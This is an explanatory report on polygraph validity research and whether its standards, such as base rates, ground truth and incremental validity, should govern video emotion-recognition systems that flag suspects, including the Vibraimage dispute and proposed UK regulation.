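# Do polygraph validity standards apply to video emotion recognition used to flag suspects?

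## How polygraph tests and video emotion systems work, and what validity means

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse, sweating and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. Police forces and security agencies use it as a lie detector, especially in the United States. Video emotion recognition is software that infers emotion, deception, aggression or intent from video of a person's face or body. Companies sell it to police, border agencies and operators of large venues, who use it to choose people for questioning.

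Polygraphs and video emotion systems both use signs from the body to infer something nobody can see directly, such as a lie or a plan to attack. They don't identify people, as facial recognition does by matching a face against stored pictures. The British Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) groups the two together for this reason as "inferential" technologies. Its examples include the polygraph and software for detecting a person pacing at a known suicide spot. *Inferential Biometrics*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, also takes the polygraph as its example of a technology that draws inferences without needing to know a person's identity.

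Researchers and courts have argued for decades over how to test the polygraph. Whether the resulting standards also apply to video emotion systems depends partly on how similar the two procedures are.

### A polygraph examination

Examiners use the polygraph for specific-incident testing and for screening. In specific-incident testing, they test people already linked to a known event, such as a theft. In screening, they test many people, such as police applicants or the staff of a nuclear weapons laboratory, without a particular event or suspect in mind.

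Either way, the examiner begins with a pretest interview, which takes from 30 minutes to two hours or longer, according to the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an expert committee's review of the research. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about medical history and goes through the questions in advance, so that both people understand them the same way. The examiner also tries to convince the examinee that the instrument works. In a common demonstration, the examinee picks a playing card or a number, denies having picked it, and then watches the examiner find the lie on the chart. The committee notes that some of these demonstrations involve deceiving the examinee.

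The examiner then attaches at least the sensors required by the *APA Standards of Practice* (2023), the rules of the American Polygraph Association, which is the examiners' professional body. Sensors around the chest and abdomen record breathing. Electrodes measure skin conductance, which rises as the sweat glands become active. A cardiovascular sensor, usually an inflated cuff on the arm, records heart rate, the size of each pulse and relative changes in blood pressure. A sensor in the seat registers movement, which helps the examiner spot countermeasures, meaning anything a person does deliberately to change the test result, such as tensing a muscle at a chosen moment. Questions come at least 20 seconds apart so that each reaction has time to rise and fade. The traces appear on a screen, and examiners call the record a chart.

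Practitioners claim that the reactions in these traces are stronger when a person lies than when the same person tells the truth. None of the traces measures lying itself, and practitioners do not say that they do. Because people differ greatly in how strongly they react to anything, the examiner must compare each reaction with another from the same person. The question formats differ mainly in where that comparison comes from.

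The most common polygraph format worldwide is the comparison question test, which compares reactions to questions about the offence with reactions to other provocative questions. A relevant question might be "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" A comparison question is about vaguer wrongdoing, such as whether the examinee has ever stolen anything, and the examiner frames it so that an innocent person will probably say no and feel uneasy about it. (In the "directed-lie" variant, the examiner tells the examinee to answer falsely.) The reasoning is that an innocent person will worry more about the comparison question and the robber more about the robbery, so a stronger reaction to the relevant questions counts as a sign of deception. The test therefore depends on what the examinee finds threatening, which the examiner can try to influence in the interview but cannot observe.

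The concealed information test instead tests for recognition of details that only a guilty person would know. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* says that the format assesses memory and does not directly aim to detect deception. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to react more to one item than to another, so they will react most strongly to the true one about one time in five by chance, and will do so on four separate questions about once in 625 times. Unlike with the comparison question test, the examiner can therefore calculate in advance how often chance alone would incriminate an innocent person, provided that the details have not leaked and no item stands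 out.

The concealed information test can be used in fewer situations than the comparison question test because it requires a known event with several unpublicised details. As the National Research Council points out, screening for unspecified acts of espionage involves no such event. Examiners can adapt the comparison question test both to investigating a known event and to screening. The US Department of Energy, for example, screened laboratory staff with a directed-lie version called the Test of Espionage and Sabotage.

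An examiner scoring a comparison question chart by hand compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question, one sensor at a time, and scores the difference from −3 to +3. By convention, a negative score means the relevant question drew the stronger reaction. With three sensors, three relevant questions and three runs through the list, the 27 scores add up to a total between −81 and +81. An agency might treat −6 or below as deceptive, +6 or above as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. The National Research Council stresses that these cut-offs are policy choices, which an agency could and should vary with its needs.

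Software can also score the chart. The American Polygraph Association's *APA Standard for Polygraph Instrumentation* (2023) sets out how the software extracts features from the traces, combines them, computes a statistical classifier, and then applies decision rules that turn the number into a category. For results meant for court, the association's *Model policy for algorithm use in evidentiary polygraph examinations* also requires the algorithm's features, mathematical transformations and decision rules to be open to view.

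A specific-incident comparison question test ends in a verdict of "Deception Indicated", "No Deception Indicated" or "Inconclusive". A concealed information test ends in "Recognition Indicated" or its opposite. Screening tests use the milder "Significant Response", which normally leads to more questions or another test. All polygraph results depend on both an interview and a measurement. An examiner who has formed an impression of the examinee over two hours may let it influence how they ask the questions and read the chart.

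### From camera to flag

In a video system, a camera replaces the polygraph's sensors, and the person need not sit down, answer questions or even know about it. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free research toolkit for analysing faces. The toolkit's stages show roughly how video emotion systems work, although it is not a security product.

First, a detector finds each face, draws a box around it and straightens it. A second network places landmarks, or points on the outline of the face and around the eyes, brows, nose and lips. Hu and colleagues trained their software on pictures with 68 or 98 landmarks each. A third network condenses the general appearance of the face into a list of numbers. The software uses the landmarks and this list to estimate action units (small, catalogued muscle movements such as raising the inner brow), the horizontal and vertical angle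 of each eye's gaze, and one emotion out of eight. It repeats this frame after frame, in real time, on ordinary hardware. Software that analyses posture or gait does something similar with the joints of the body. A system that watches a crowd must also track which face or body belongs to whom as people move.

Some products measure features that a human observer cannot see. Vibraimage, a system of Russian origin, is one of several that measure tiny involuntary head movements. Software can also estimate a pulse from skin colour, because each heartbeat pushes blood into the vessels of the face and slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. The program averages the colour of the cheeks and forehead in each frame, filters out changes too slow or too fast to be a heartbeat, and takes the strongest remaining rhythm as the heart rate. Lighting and head movement affect the colour much more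 than the pulse does, so the program has to separate a faint signal from larger disturbances. Lie detection researchers have taken an interest in this technique. *SVC 2026* (2026), a research competition, pairs a contest in detecting deception with one in measuring physiological signals remotely. If the technique works well enough, a camera across the room can record one of the signals that a polygraph measures.

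A model then turns the features into a score. Developers train it on labelled examples, such as clips marked as showing a lie or not, and adjust its internal weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The score might be a number between 0 and 1, and the vendor or the customer chooses a threshold. If a person's score exceeds it, the system produces a flag, which marks them for questioning, search or further checks. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83 per cent chance of hostile intent only if someone has checked such scores against what people went on to do, in a population like the one being filmed.

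One recent project combines the two technologies. For *MuDD*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 130 university students, who had each privately chosen a number from 1 to 10. A recorded voice asked about every number twice, and the participants denied their chosen number each time, so 2 of each person's 20 answers were lies. This is a simple form of the concealed information test. The team recorded skin conductance, video and sound, and trained one network, the "teacher", on the skin signal. They trained a second network, the "student", to match the teacher's outputs and internal representations as well as predict the correct labels. The student receives only video or only sound, so it can be used without electrodes after training.

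The experiment by Jiang and colleagues keeps the polygraph's central technique, since the software finds the hidden number by comparing one person's reactions to all ten numbers. Software analyzing video from a station concourse can't do this because nobody has questioned the passers-by. It can compare a person only with other people or with a few earlier seconds of the same walk.

### Emotion, deception, intent, and "suspect AI"

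Vendors claim that their systems detect different things, and each kind of claim has to be checked differently. A claim about emotion is about the person's present state, such as being angry now. A claim about deception can be checked only if the person has made a statement. A claim about aggression or intent is about something the person has not yet done, so it can be confirmed only later, if at all. In practice, people confuse these claims. A guard who treats a high anger score as a warning of violence infers anger from the face and then an attack from the anger, and evidence for the first inference doesn't show whether the second is sound.

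The setting matters as much. The border systems iBorderCtrl and AVATAR analyse travellers while they answer questions in an interview. This is still screening when no particular offence is being investigated, but the travellers know they are being assessed. Software used on a crowd analyses everyone who passes. In the Home Office example of the suicide spot, software analyses live CCTV and alerts a police station when somebody repeatedly paces the area. An officer can check from the footage whether the person is pacing, but not whether a stranger has hostile intent, so a flag for intent is much harder to verify at the time.

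In *Suspect AI*, Wright (2020) coined the title term for systems that automatically sort people into suspects and non-suspects. The term is a deliberate pun, as Wright, who studied Vibraimage, argues that such systems are themselves suspect, or untrustworthy, because outsiders cannot establish what they measure. The term is useful for describing what the software does, whatever the evidence on a given product shows, but using it as a verdict on all such software assumes from the start that none of it can be trusted.

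An AI-assessed suspect is a person treated as suspicious because an automated system flagged them, whether or not they have done anything. According to Wright, they may be questioned or detained, or lose a job, a promotion or a visa. In a specific-incident polygraph test, by contrast, suspicion normally comes before the test, from a witness or a missing key, and American Polygraph Association rules require the examinee's informed consent. When a crowd camera flags someone, the flag may be the only reason to suspect them.

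### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if measuring the same person again under the same conditions gives the same result. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Criterion validity, also called accuracy, is how well the results match the ground truth, which is independent knowledge of who was lying or dangerous. Construct validity is evidence for the theory of why the measured signal should reveal what the test is meant to detect.

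The National Research Council illustrates reliability, accuracy and construct validity with airport luggage X-ray machines. A machine is reliable if it shows the same items when a bag goes through twice, when a different operator looks at the image, or when someone turns the bag on its side. It is accurate if, over a series of trials, operators pick out the dangerous objects and pass the harmless ones. It has construct validity because engineers know from physics how different materials absorb X-rays, and so have grounds to expect that the machine will reveal a weapon hidden in a way that nobody has yet tried in a trial.

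Software can seem more reliable than it is. A fixed program gives the same video file the same score every time, which removes the disagreement between examiners that affects the polygraph. But a reliable test must also give consistent results when it measures the same person again. If the system flags a calm traveller on Monday but not on Tuesday, when they are just as calm, or under one camera's lighting but not another's, the test is unreliable even though the program scores each file consistently.

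Criterion validity can't be measured without an agreed target, and agencies do not always have one. Officials at the US Department of Energy told the National Research Council that their polygraph screening was meant to find serious security breaches. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 produced significant responses, and the department cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. If the target was espionage, all 85 were false alarms, assuming none of them was hiding something worse. Yet the department's examiners seemed to count an admission of "pillow talk" as a success. The same could easily happen with video systems. If a system sold to detect hostile intent flags a man and a search finds a little cannabis, the operator might count the flag as correct.

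In the collections of faces used to train emotion recognition software, the label "angry" usually records how an annotator judged the picture. Software that agrees with such labels judges expressions as annotators do, but this does not show whether the people in the pictures were angry.

In the version of polygraph theory that the National Research Council sets out, lying produces psychological arousal, arousal produces bodily reactions, the instrument records those reactions, and the scoring turns them into a judgement. Each step needs its own support. The same is true of a video system, which assumes that an inner state produces a movement of the face or body, then extracts a feature from that movement and turns it into a score and then a flag. Good engineering strengthens the later steps but not the link between the inner state and the movement.

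It is debatable how much a test's theory should count. The committee regarded accuracy as indispensable, and thought construct validity gives confidence that a test will work with people, settings and countermeasures that no trial has covered. It also accepted that a test with a weak theory might still be useful in a setting where trials had shown it to be accurate enough. A defender of video screening can fairly cite this point, but it applies only to the conditions the trials covered.

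Incremental validity is what a test adds to the accuracy of methods already in use. A camera that flags only the people whom an experienced guard would have stopped anyway may be accurate and still add nothing. A test can also be useful without being valid, because people may confess to a machine, or stay away from it, if they believe it works. The National Research Council treats such effects as real but separate from validity, since any device that people believed in would produce them.

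### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 100 people take a test, and we know which 50 are lying and which 50 are telling the truth. The figures below are scaled down from a hypothetical case from the National Research Council.

| | Liars | Truth-tellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that the test flags, here 8 of 50, or 16 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are real targets, here 40 of 48, or about 83 per cent.

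Sensitivity, the first of these figures, is easily confused with positive predictive value, the last. Sensitivity is the share of liars who are flagged, while positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are lying. An officer who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value. It also depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who really have the condition sought. The base rate is 50 per cent in the table but a tiny fraction in most screening, which lowers the positive predictive value.

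All these figures change with the threshold for flagging someone. If the examiners in the example demand stronger evidence, so that they catch only 25 of the 50 liars, they will wrongly flag about 2 truth-tellers instead of 8. The test is no better at telling liars from truth-tellers, because the examiners make fewer false accusations only by missing more liars. A vendor's low false positive rate is therefore incomplete without the sensitivity at the same threshold.

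To compare tests independently of that choice, researchers plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called the accuracy index or A, runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0 (perfect). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truth-teller. The table comes from a test with an A of 0.90.

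On the curve that the National Research Council uses as its illustration, a test with an A of 0.80 can correctly classify 72.5 per cent of both liars and truth-tellers, so A is not the percentage of correct results. With a stricter threshold, the same test flags half the liars and 12 per cent of the truth-tellers, while a looser one flags 88 per cent of the liars and half the truth-tellers.

The more familiar "per cent correct" is a poor substitute, partly because testers can raise it by declining to answer. Suppose an examiner declares the 30 hardest of 100 charts inconclusive and judges 63 of the other 70 correctly. The examiner's accuracy is 90 per cent if the inconclusive charts are left out, but only 63 of the 100 people received a correct verdict. A video developer inflates accuracy in the same way by dropping clips in which the software failed to track the face.

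## What a century of polygraph research found

Researchers have tested the polygraph for about a century, and practitioners have claimed very high accuracy for it all that time. The National Research Council's 2003 review said that studies had rarely supported those claims. Its committee had to evaluate polygraph screening of government employees, especially at the Department of Energy's laboratories. But almost all the usable research concerned investigations of specific incidents, so most of the committee's figures describe an easier task than screening.

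### How the 2003 review reached its figures

The committee found 217 reports of 194 separate studies. It accepted a study only if it described the procedure well enough for others to repeat it, established the truth independently of the test, covered both guilty and innocent people, and gave enough numbers to calculate accuracy. The people scoring the charts could not know who was guilty, and experimenters had to assign guilt and innocence properly. Only 57 of the 194 studies met these conditions and had usable data. The committee called the conditions minimal, and it did not think highly of most of the 57. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5 for how well the design ruled out other explanations, only 18 per cent of them averaged 2 or better.

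In a typical laboratory study, some participants commit a staged theft, others do not, and everyone then denies it to an examiner. A National Research Council committee compiled 52 laboratory datasets covering 3,099 examinations, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets ran from 0.81 to 0.91. Seven field studies, which drew 582 tests from the case files of police and examiners, had a median of 0.89. With so few field studies, the committee could not distinguish this median from the laboratory one.

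The results varied widely around these medians. Among studies whose cut-off wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of truthful people, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The committee found that test format, sample size, study quality and source of funding explained little of this variation. More recent studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones. An agency setting up a polygraph programme could not tell from the median how accurate its own would be.

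The National Research Council concluded that specific-incident tests can tell lying from truth-telling "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". It limited this conclusion to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures. Even the polygraph's leading critics accept that the tests do better than chance. The argument has been about how much better they do outside the studies.

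### Why the committee thought its own figures too high

Practitioners argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy because a suspect facing prison has more to fear from being caught lying than a student playing a part, and so should react more clearly. But an innocent suspect facing prison also has more to fear, and may react to the relevant questions just as a liar would. The committee found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence for the practitioners' view. It gave more weight to experience with medical tests, which seldom perform as well in general use as in their first trials. Those trials tend to compare people who clearly have a disease with people who clearly don't, and experts run them under the best conditions. Likewise, in polygraph experiments everyone's guilt or innocence is clear-cut, the examiners and equipment are better than usual, and the test comes right after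 the mock crime.

Field studies test real suspects, so researchers have to establish who was guilty, and they usually rely on confessions. But the polygraph result affects who confesses. Police press harder when a suspect has failed, and a suspect who believes in the machine may then confess. In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, 300 guilty suspects in a city take the test and 200 fail. Of those who fail, 30 per cent confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass.

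| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 300 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 70 | 86% |

A researcher who later reviews the files sees only the 70 confirmed cases and reports a sensitivity of 86 per cent, when the true figure is 67 per cent. The study leaves out the 90 guilty people who passed and never confessed, who account for most of the test's mistakes.

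The size of the error depends on how much more often guilty people confess after failing the test than after passing it. If they are three times as likely to confess after failing, as in the example, a test with true sensitivity *s* will appear to have a sensitivity of 3*s*/(1 + 2*s*). A coin toss, with a true sensitivity of 50 per cent, would appear to have a sensitivity of 75 per cent. If the police interrogate only those who fail, and nobody else confesses, every confirmed guilty suspect will have failed, so the test will appear to have a sensitivity of 100 per cent however inaccurate it is.

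Innocent suspects can be selected in a similar way. One who fails the test and does not confess enters the study only if other evidence clears them, and the police may stop looking for such evidence once they think they have the culprit. Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the outcome does not help much, because the cases have already been selected.

A field experiment would avoid this. The committee suggested running real examinations in which some examiners unknowingly see tracings from another person in the next room, filing the results away unused, and establishing the truth later by other means. It found no field experiments in the polygraph literature.

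The committee also worried about who had funded the research. Most of the money came from agencies that rely on the polygraph, and two agencies did not provide unclassified reports that the committee had requested. The committee heard allegations that agencies had suppressed unwelcome findings, but it did not investigate them. It saw little difference in results between funding sources, though it could classify the sources only crudely.

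### Theory, screening and computerised scoring

The National Research Council found the theory behind the polygraph "quite weak" and saw no serious effort at construct validation. The reactions the polygraph records have many causes besides lying. People can also alter all these reactions deliberately, so the committee had no confidence that the measured accuracy would hold when people used countermeasures.

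The National Research Council also did not accept that findings from specific-incident studies could be generalised to screening. Screening questions are vague, so two people who have committed the same small infraction may disagree about whether a "no" is a lie, and react differently. A few researchers had simulated screening, but with staged offences that everyone involved knew were the point of the exercise. The most favourable result, an accuracy index of 0.90, came from a study of the Department of Energy's format, the Test of Espionage and Sabotage. The Council explains that the study's procedure favoured the test. Examiners who had flagged an innocent participant could question them further, and some of these participants were removed from the study when the examiner found another explanation for their reactions. Nobody looked for reasons to remove guilty participants whom the test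 had caught, so the exclusions reduced only the count of false alarms.

In several simulations, examiners did better than chance at telling who was lying but could not tell which answer was the lie. This is a problem for a method that compares reactions to particular questions. The one study of a real screening programme covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index was 0.81, in the bottom quarter of all the studies, and the study did not meet the committee's minimum criteria. Its questions were also about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which an investigator can check far more easily than disloyalty.

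The committee could not establish whether the test works equally well on everyone. In 1,141 training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph institute, truthful African American examinees received false positive results significantly more often than truthful white examinees. No research report existed for these examinations, and a later set of 375 examinations showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

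By 2003, neither research nor practice had shown that computerised scoring was more accurate than scoring by hand, although a program can use more of the record than a human scorer and weight it better. Heo and Hwang (2025), in *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, report that five older programs did poorly on 97 sets of charts from criminal cases, particularly at recognising truthful people. They trained a neural network on recordings from a staged theft of a ring, and it detected about 97 per cent of the deceptive responses.

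The result is impressive, but it comes from an easier problem than the criminal charts. Heo and Hwang discarded 13 of 91 recordings because the participants moved too much. They took nine sets of questions from each of the remaining 78 and repeatedly trained the network on nine-tenths of the 702 items, testing it on the rest. Unless they kept each person's nine items together, the same people will have appeared in both the training and test data, and the network may have done well partly by learning their individual patterns. A test on new people from real investigations would settle whether the 2003 finding still holds.

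### The 85 employees

A scoring method cannot help an agency that has not decided what it is looking for. For example, some representatives of the Department of Energy's screening programme told the National Research Council that the programme was highly accurate because all 85 people it had flagged among the first 2,000 had some minor infraction to admit.

All 85 were false alarms, as far as anyone knows, if the test's target was serious security breaches, as the department stated. If the target was any infraction, the 85 count as successes, but everyone else among the other 1,915 people who had committed an infraction counts as a miss. The committee heard repeatedly that almost everyone who has held a security clearance has committed at least one infraction. If so, the test detected 85 offenders out of nearly 2,000, a sensitivity of about 4 per cent.

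The programme looks accurate only if its staff apply the broad definition to the people it flagged and the narrow one to the people it passed. An accuracy figure calculated that way is meaningless, because almost any device would score well. As a check, the committee suggested interrogating some of those who had passed as if they had failed, to see how many also had something to confess.

### The dispute since 2003

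The 2003 review alarmed the polygraph profession, and the American Polygraph Association responded by requiring its members to use techniques of proven accuracy from 2012. To find out which techniques qualified, it commissioned *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011) from Gougler, Nelson and colleagues. They pooled 38 studies and found that 89 per cent of decisions were correct in comparison question tests about a single issue, and 85 per cent in those covering several. These percentages exclude inconclusive results, which made up 11 per cent of the single-issue tests, so about 79 in 100 people who took a single-issue test received a correct verdict.

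Gougler and colleagues also left two techniques out of the averages because their reported accuracy, above 99 per cent, was so much higher than the rest. The developers of both techniques had helped produce the supporting studies. In a small study of one technique, the researchers removed a truthful participant who had falsely confessed, then reported perfect accuracy. For the other technique, Gougler and colleagues at first received only the cases that the scorers had judged correctly. Leaving these techniques out was sensible, and it lowered the averages. Gougler and colleagues also concede that reliance on confessions may have inflated the remaining field results.

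Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published after 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They hold that the test's error rate is still unknown and that its supporters have misrepresented the 2003 review as an endorsement. For example, in CREST's *The Polygraph*, a recorded debate from a British centre for security research, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin defends the polygraph partly by saying that the 2003 review reported accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent for single-issue tests. That range closely matches the middle half of the review's accuracy index values, but the index is not a percentage of correct results. The review committee also thought those values were too high for real cases.

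*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) is the largest defence of that test. It covers 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. Of those datasets, 59 were too recent for the National Research Council's 2003 review, which accepted fewer than a third of the studies it found. Honts and colleagues included nearly every available English-language study of specific-issue tests, including some they knew earlier reviewers had judged substandard, so that they could test whether the features critics complain about affect accuracy.

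They measured the correlation between actual guilt or innocence and the test result, with an inconclusive result penalized less than an error. The average was 0.69, which converts to an accuracy index of 0.91. They say this figure is stricter than the National Research Council's from 2003 because the Council ignored inconclusive results. But the Council treated "inconclusive" as a middle category, which gave it two points on the curve for each study that used one.

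The two estimates are close, as Honts and colleagues acknowledge, but the two sides disagree about whether such a figure describes real cases. In the 2021 analysis, the correlation was 0.77 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. Honts and colleagues infer that experiments, if anything, understate the test's accuracy in the field. But the confession problem would produce the same pattern, because it inflates field results but not experimental ones. Nearly all the field studies used confessions to identify the guilty, and Honts and colleagues call this uniformity "clearly a weakness".

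Two field studies provide evidence that confessions do not fully explain the correlations found in field research. Both used paired testing, in which examiners test people whose accounts contradict each other, so at least one person must be lying. Their correlations were 0.72 and 0.80, compared with a simple average of 0.71 across field studies. If confessions had badly inflated the other studies' results, these two should have had lower correlations. But there are only two such studies, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method.

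In 1991, Iacono published a thought experiment in which a polygraph test no better than chance looks accurate in a study. Defenders of the polygraph responded in *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), in the polygraph association's journal. Honts and colleagues object that critics treat the thought experiment as evidence, and they are right that such arithmetic shows only how large the bias could be. Nobody has measured the actual bias, so the real error rate remains unknown, as Iacono and Ben-Shakhar maintain.

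Honts and colleagues point out that researchers on both sides have professional stakes in the answer. Handler, one of the three, worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection technology, and had sat on the association's 2011 committee. Even so, their 2021 paper describes an FBI policy, revealed in a court case, of treating inconclusive results as deceptive. Honts calculated that only 17 per cent of innocent people tested under that policy would avoid interrogation.

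Honts and colleagues also tried to show what the test adds. When 66 per cent of examinees are guilty, a result indicating deception raises the probability of guilt to about 90 per cent, a much larger gain than a layperson's impression provides. But detectives also have witnesses, records and physical evidence, and the National Research Council found essentially no research on whether the polygraph improves on what investigators already know.

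### Why the concealed information test has the stronger theory

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar criticize the comparison question test. The concealed information test has a better explanation, based on the orienting response, an involuntary reaction to something new or personally significant. To a burglar, the entrance they used stands out in a list of possible entrances. An innocent person may be terrified, but the fear affects every item alike, so comparing the items cancels it out. In a comparison question test, the relevant questions provoke the fear of a false accusation, and reactions to those questions count against the examinee.

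In the CREST debate, the psychologist Aldert Vrij ranks polygraph tests on this basis, with the concealed information test at the top, the comparison question test about a specific incident below it, and tests with no known incident at the bottom. Grubin replies that the comparison question test has a theory too, since personally experienced events demand more mental processing than mere accusations do. That may explain why a guilty person reacts, but not why an innocent person should reliably react more to a vague question about past wrongdoing than to an accusation of murder.

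The concealed information test has a better theoretical basis than the comparison question test, but it has not yet been shown to be clearly more accurate. In its 2003 review, the National Research Council reported a median accuracy index of 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison question tests, and called the evidence for a difference "suggestive but far from conclusive". Honts and colleagues add that the concealed information test misses many guilty people in the field, and that nobody has a good theory of which details a criminal will remember. They estimate that even in Japan, where police use the test routinely, it figures in only about 0.6 per cent of criminal investigations.

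*Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) tried the same format with and without electrodes. In a staged crime, 20 people stole examination questions while 19 others waited. Everyone then looked at pictures of crime details mixed with neutral ones, once attached to a polygraph and once in front of an eye tracker. A program classified 94.9 per cent of them correctly from their eye movements. The polygraph examiner correctly judged 88.2 per cent, excluding five people whose recordings were inconclusive. With those five included, the examiner reached a correct verdict on 30 of the 39, or 77 per cent.

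The eye tracker classified 37 of 39 people correctly, and two more mistakes would have brought its accuracy below 90 per cent. This is promising for a contactless sensor, but the procedure still depends on a known crime and on details that only the culprit has seen.

### Eight criteria for a valid test

The National Research Council spread its standards across many separate findings. Those standards and the later dispute yield eight criteria for any test that infers deception or intent from the body.

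1. A defined target. The agency must decide before testing what counts as a correct flag, and apply the same definition to the people whom the test passes.
2. Independent ground truth. Researchers must establish who was lying or dangerous by means that the test result cannot influence, and must do so for everyone tested.
3. Reliability. A second test of the same person under the same conditions should give the same result. Polygraph researchers have mostly checked something narrower, according to the National Research Council, namely whether two scorers agree about one chart.
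4. A tested theory. There should be evidence for each step between the inner state and the score, including evidence that other states, such as an innocent person's fear, do not produce the same signal.
5. Accuracy in the intended setting. The trial should use the kinds of people, questions, equipment and stakes that the test will meet in use. A result from specific-incident testing does not count as evidence for screening.
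6. Error counts at the real base rate. In most polygraph studies, around half the examinees were guilty, whereas in screening hardly any are. The developer should state how many innocent people the test will flag for each real target it finds, with inconclusive results included.
7. Resistance to countermeasures. Examinees can alter their responses, so accuracy among people who are not trying to do so is insufficient evidence for a security test.
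8. Incremental validity. The test must improve on the decisions that staff already make with the information they have, and beating an untrained person's guess does not establish that.

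## Three views on whether the polygraph criteria carry over

The eight criteria come from arguments about the polygraph, which uses sensors attached to the body, so a company selling video software can reasonably ask why a camera should have to meet them. Some researchers answer that the criteria apply to any test that infers something hidden about a person. Developers and a few scholars argue for judging video screening by other standards. Privacy campaigners and some philosophers and lawyers think accuracy cannot justify the screening, because reading people's inner states without their consent is wrong or disproportionate even when the reading is correct.

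### The same criteria whatever the sensor

In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the National Research Council calculated how many loyal employees a screening test would wrongly accuse for each spy it caught. It added that its conclusions "apply to any diagnostic procedure that achieves a similar level of accuracy". The calculation uses only the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and the base rate. If a camera and a polygraph are equally accurate, and agencies use them at the same threshold on the same people, they will produce about the same number of false accusations.

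The committee's statement is conditional, so its conclusion might not apply to a video system much more accurate than the polygraph. But someone would first have to show that the system was more accurate, and the criteria describe how to do that. The testing method therefore carries over, but the polygraph's accuracy in past studies is not evidence of how well a video system performs.

The review also covered prediction, which matters more for video than for most polygraph tests. An agency that screens job applicants by polygraph uses evidence of past conduct, such as taking drugs, to predict a different kind of conduct, such as leaking secrets. The National Research Council held that this inference is valid only if someone has specified and tested a plausible theory connecting the two, and it found no explicit statement of one. Software that flags hostile intent also predicts a future act,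 but from a tense face or a head movement, neither of which is misconduct.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues from PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, want to write this position into law. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026), their response to the Home Office, they argue that any list of regulated technologies would need revising almost as soon as it came into force. They would instead regulate activities, including any inference or prediction that the police, or private companies trying to prevent crime, make from a person's body or behaviour. They write, "Technologies that lack a sound scientific basis should fall outside permissible activities."

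Under their scheme, a regulator would sort uses by risk. A camera that switches on when a body enters the frame would be low-risk, and its operator would only have to follow a code of practice and maintain a transparency register. The polygraph and all automated detection of emotion or lies would be high-risk. For these, the regulator would have to approve the underlying science, certify the product and authorise the particular use. Oswald and colleagues expect that neither emotion detection nor the polygraph would pass. They base this judgement on the present evidence, and a good enough trial could overturn it.

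Their interviews with law enforcement officers suggest why they want a regulator to do the testing. They found a worrying susceptibility to "snake oil", with vendors repackaging ordinary language models as bespoke products without disclosing how they worked. A rigorous evaluation can take up to 30 per cent of a project's budget, which tempts a police force to accept the supplier's assurances instead. A regulator could spread that cost across the 43 forces in England and Wales. JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, also wants a legal test of scientific validity "to exclude pseudo-scientific inferential tools".

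In 1980 the Virginia Department of Commerce was working with the state police to compare the polygraph with a device said to detect stress in the voice. Its report on such devices found no conclusive evidence of validity in the literature and noted that an operator could use them without the speaker's knowledge. Leonetti (2017), in *Abracadabra, Hocus Pocus, Same Song, Different Chorus*, treats newer lie detection methods as the latest version of an old search for a "scientific talisman" that would separate the guilty from the innocent.

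However, the polygraph itself is a poor benchmark, because a device that matched it would have the same unknown error rate in real cases. The criteria are stricter than that benchmark, since the polygraph does not meet all of them either.

### Reasons to judge video differently

Viktor Minkin, the Russian biometrics researcher who developed Vibraimage, has publicly answered Wright's criticism of the system. In a statement that Wright quoted in The Conversation, Minkin denied that Vibraimage is an AI technology and said that it uses principles of physics, cybernetics and physiology, along with "transparent equations for emotions calculations". He suggested that people may assume it is fake because contactless detection "looks so fantastic" and because they associate it with Russia. Minkin also published a technical response to Wright's paper.

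Minkin argued in 2019 that no standardised measures of a person's psychophysiological state exist. According to Wright, Minkin therefore compared the head movement measurements from different versions of the Vibraimage software with one another, and reported a very low error rate.

Minkin has identified a real difficulty, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring anger or hostile intent. But agreement between versions of one program is at best evidence of reliability, not validity.

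In 2018, Ōkubo and colleagues, who had no apparent commercial connection to Vibraimage, compared its scores with established psychological tests and found almost no statistically significant correlations. They did not rule out that Vibraimage could detect a suspicious person, but they concluded, in Wright's translation, that "we do not understand what it is measuring".

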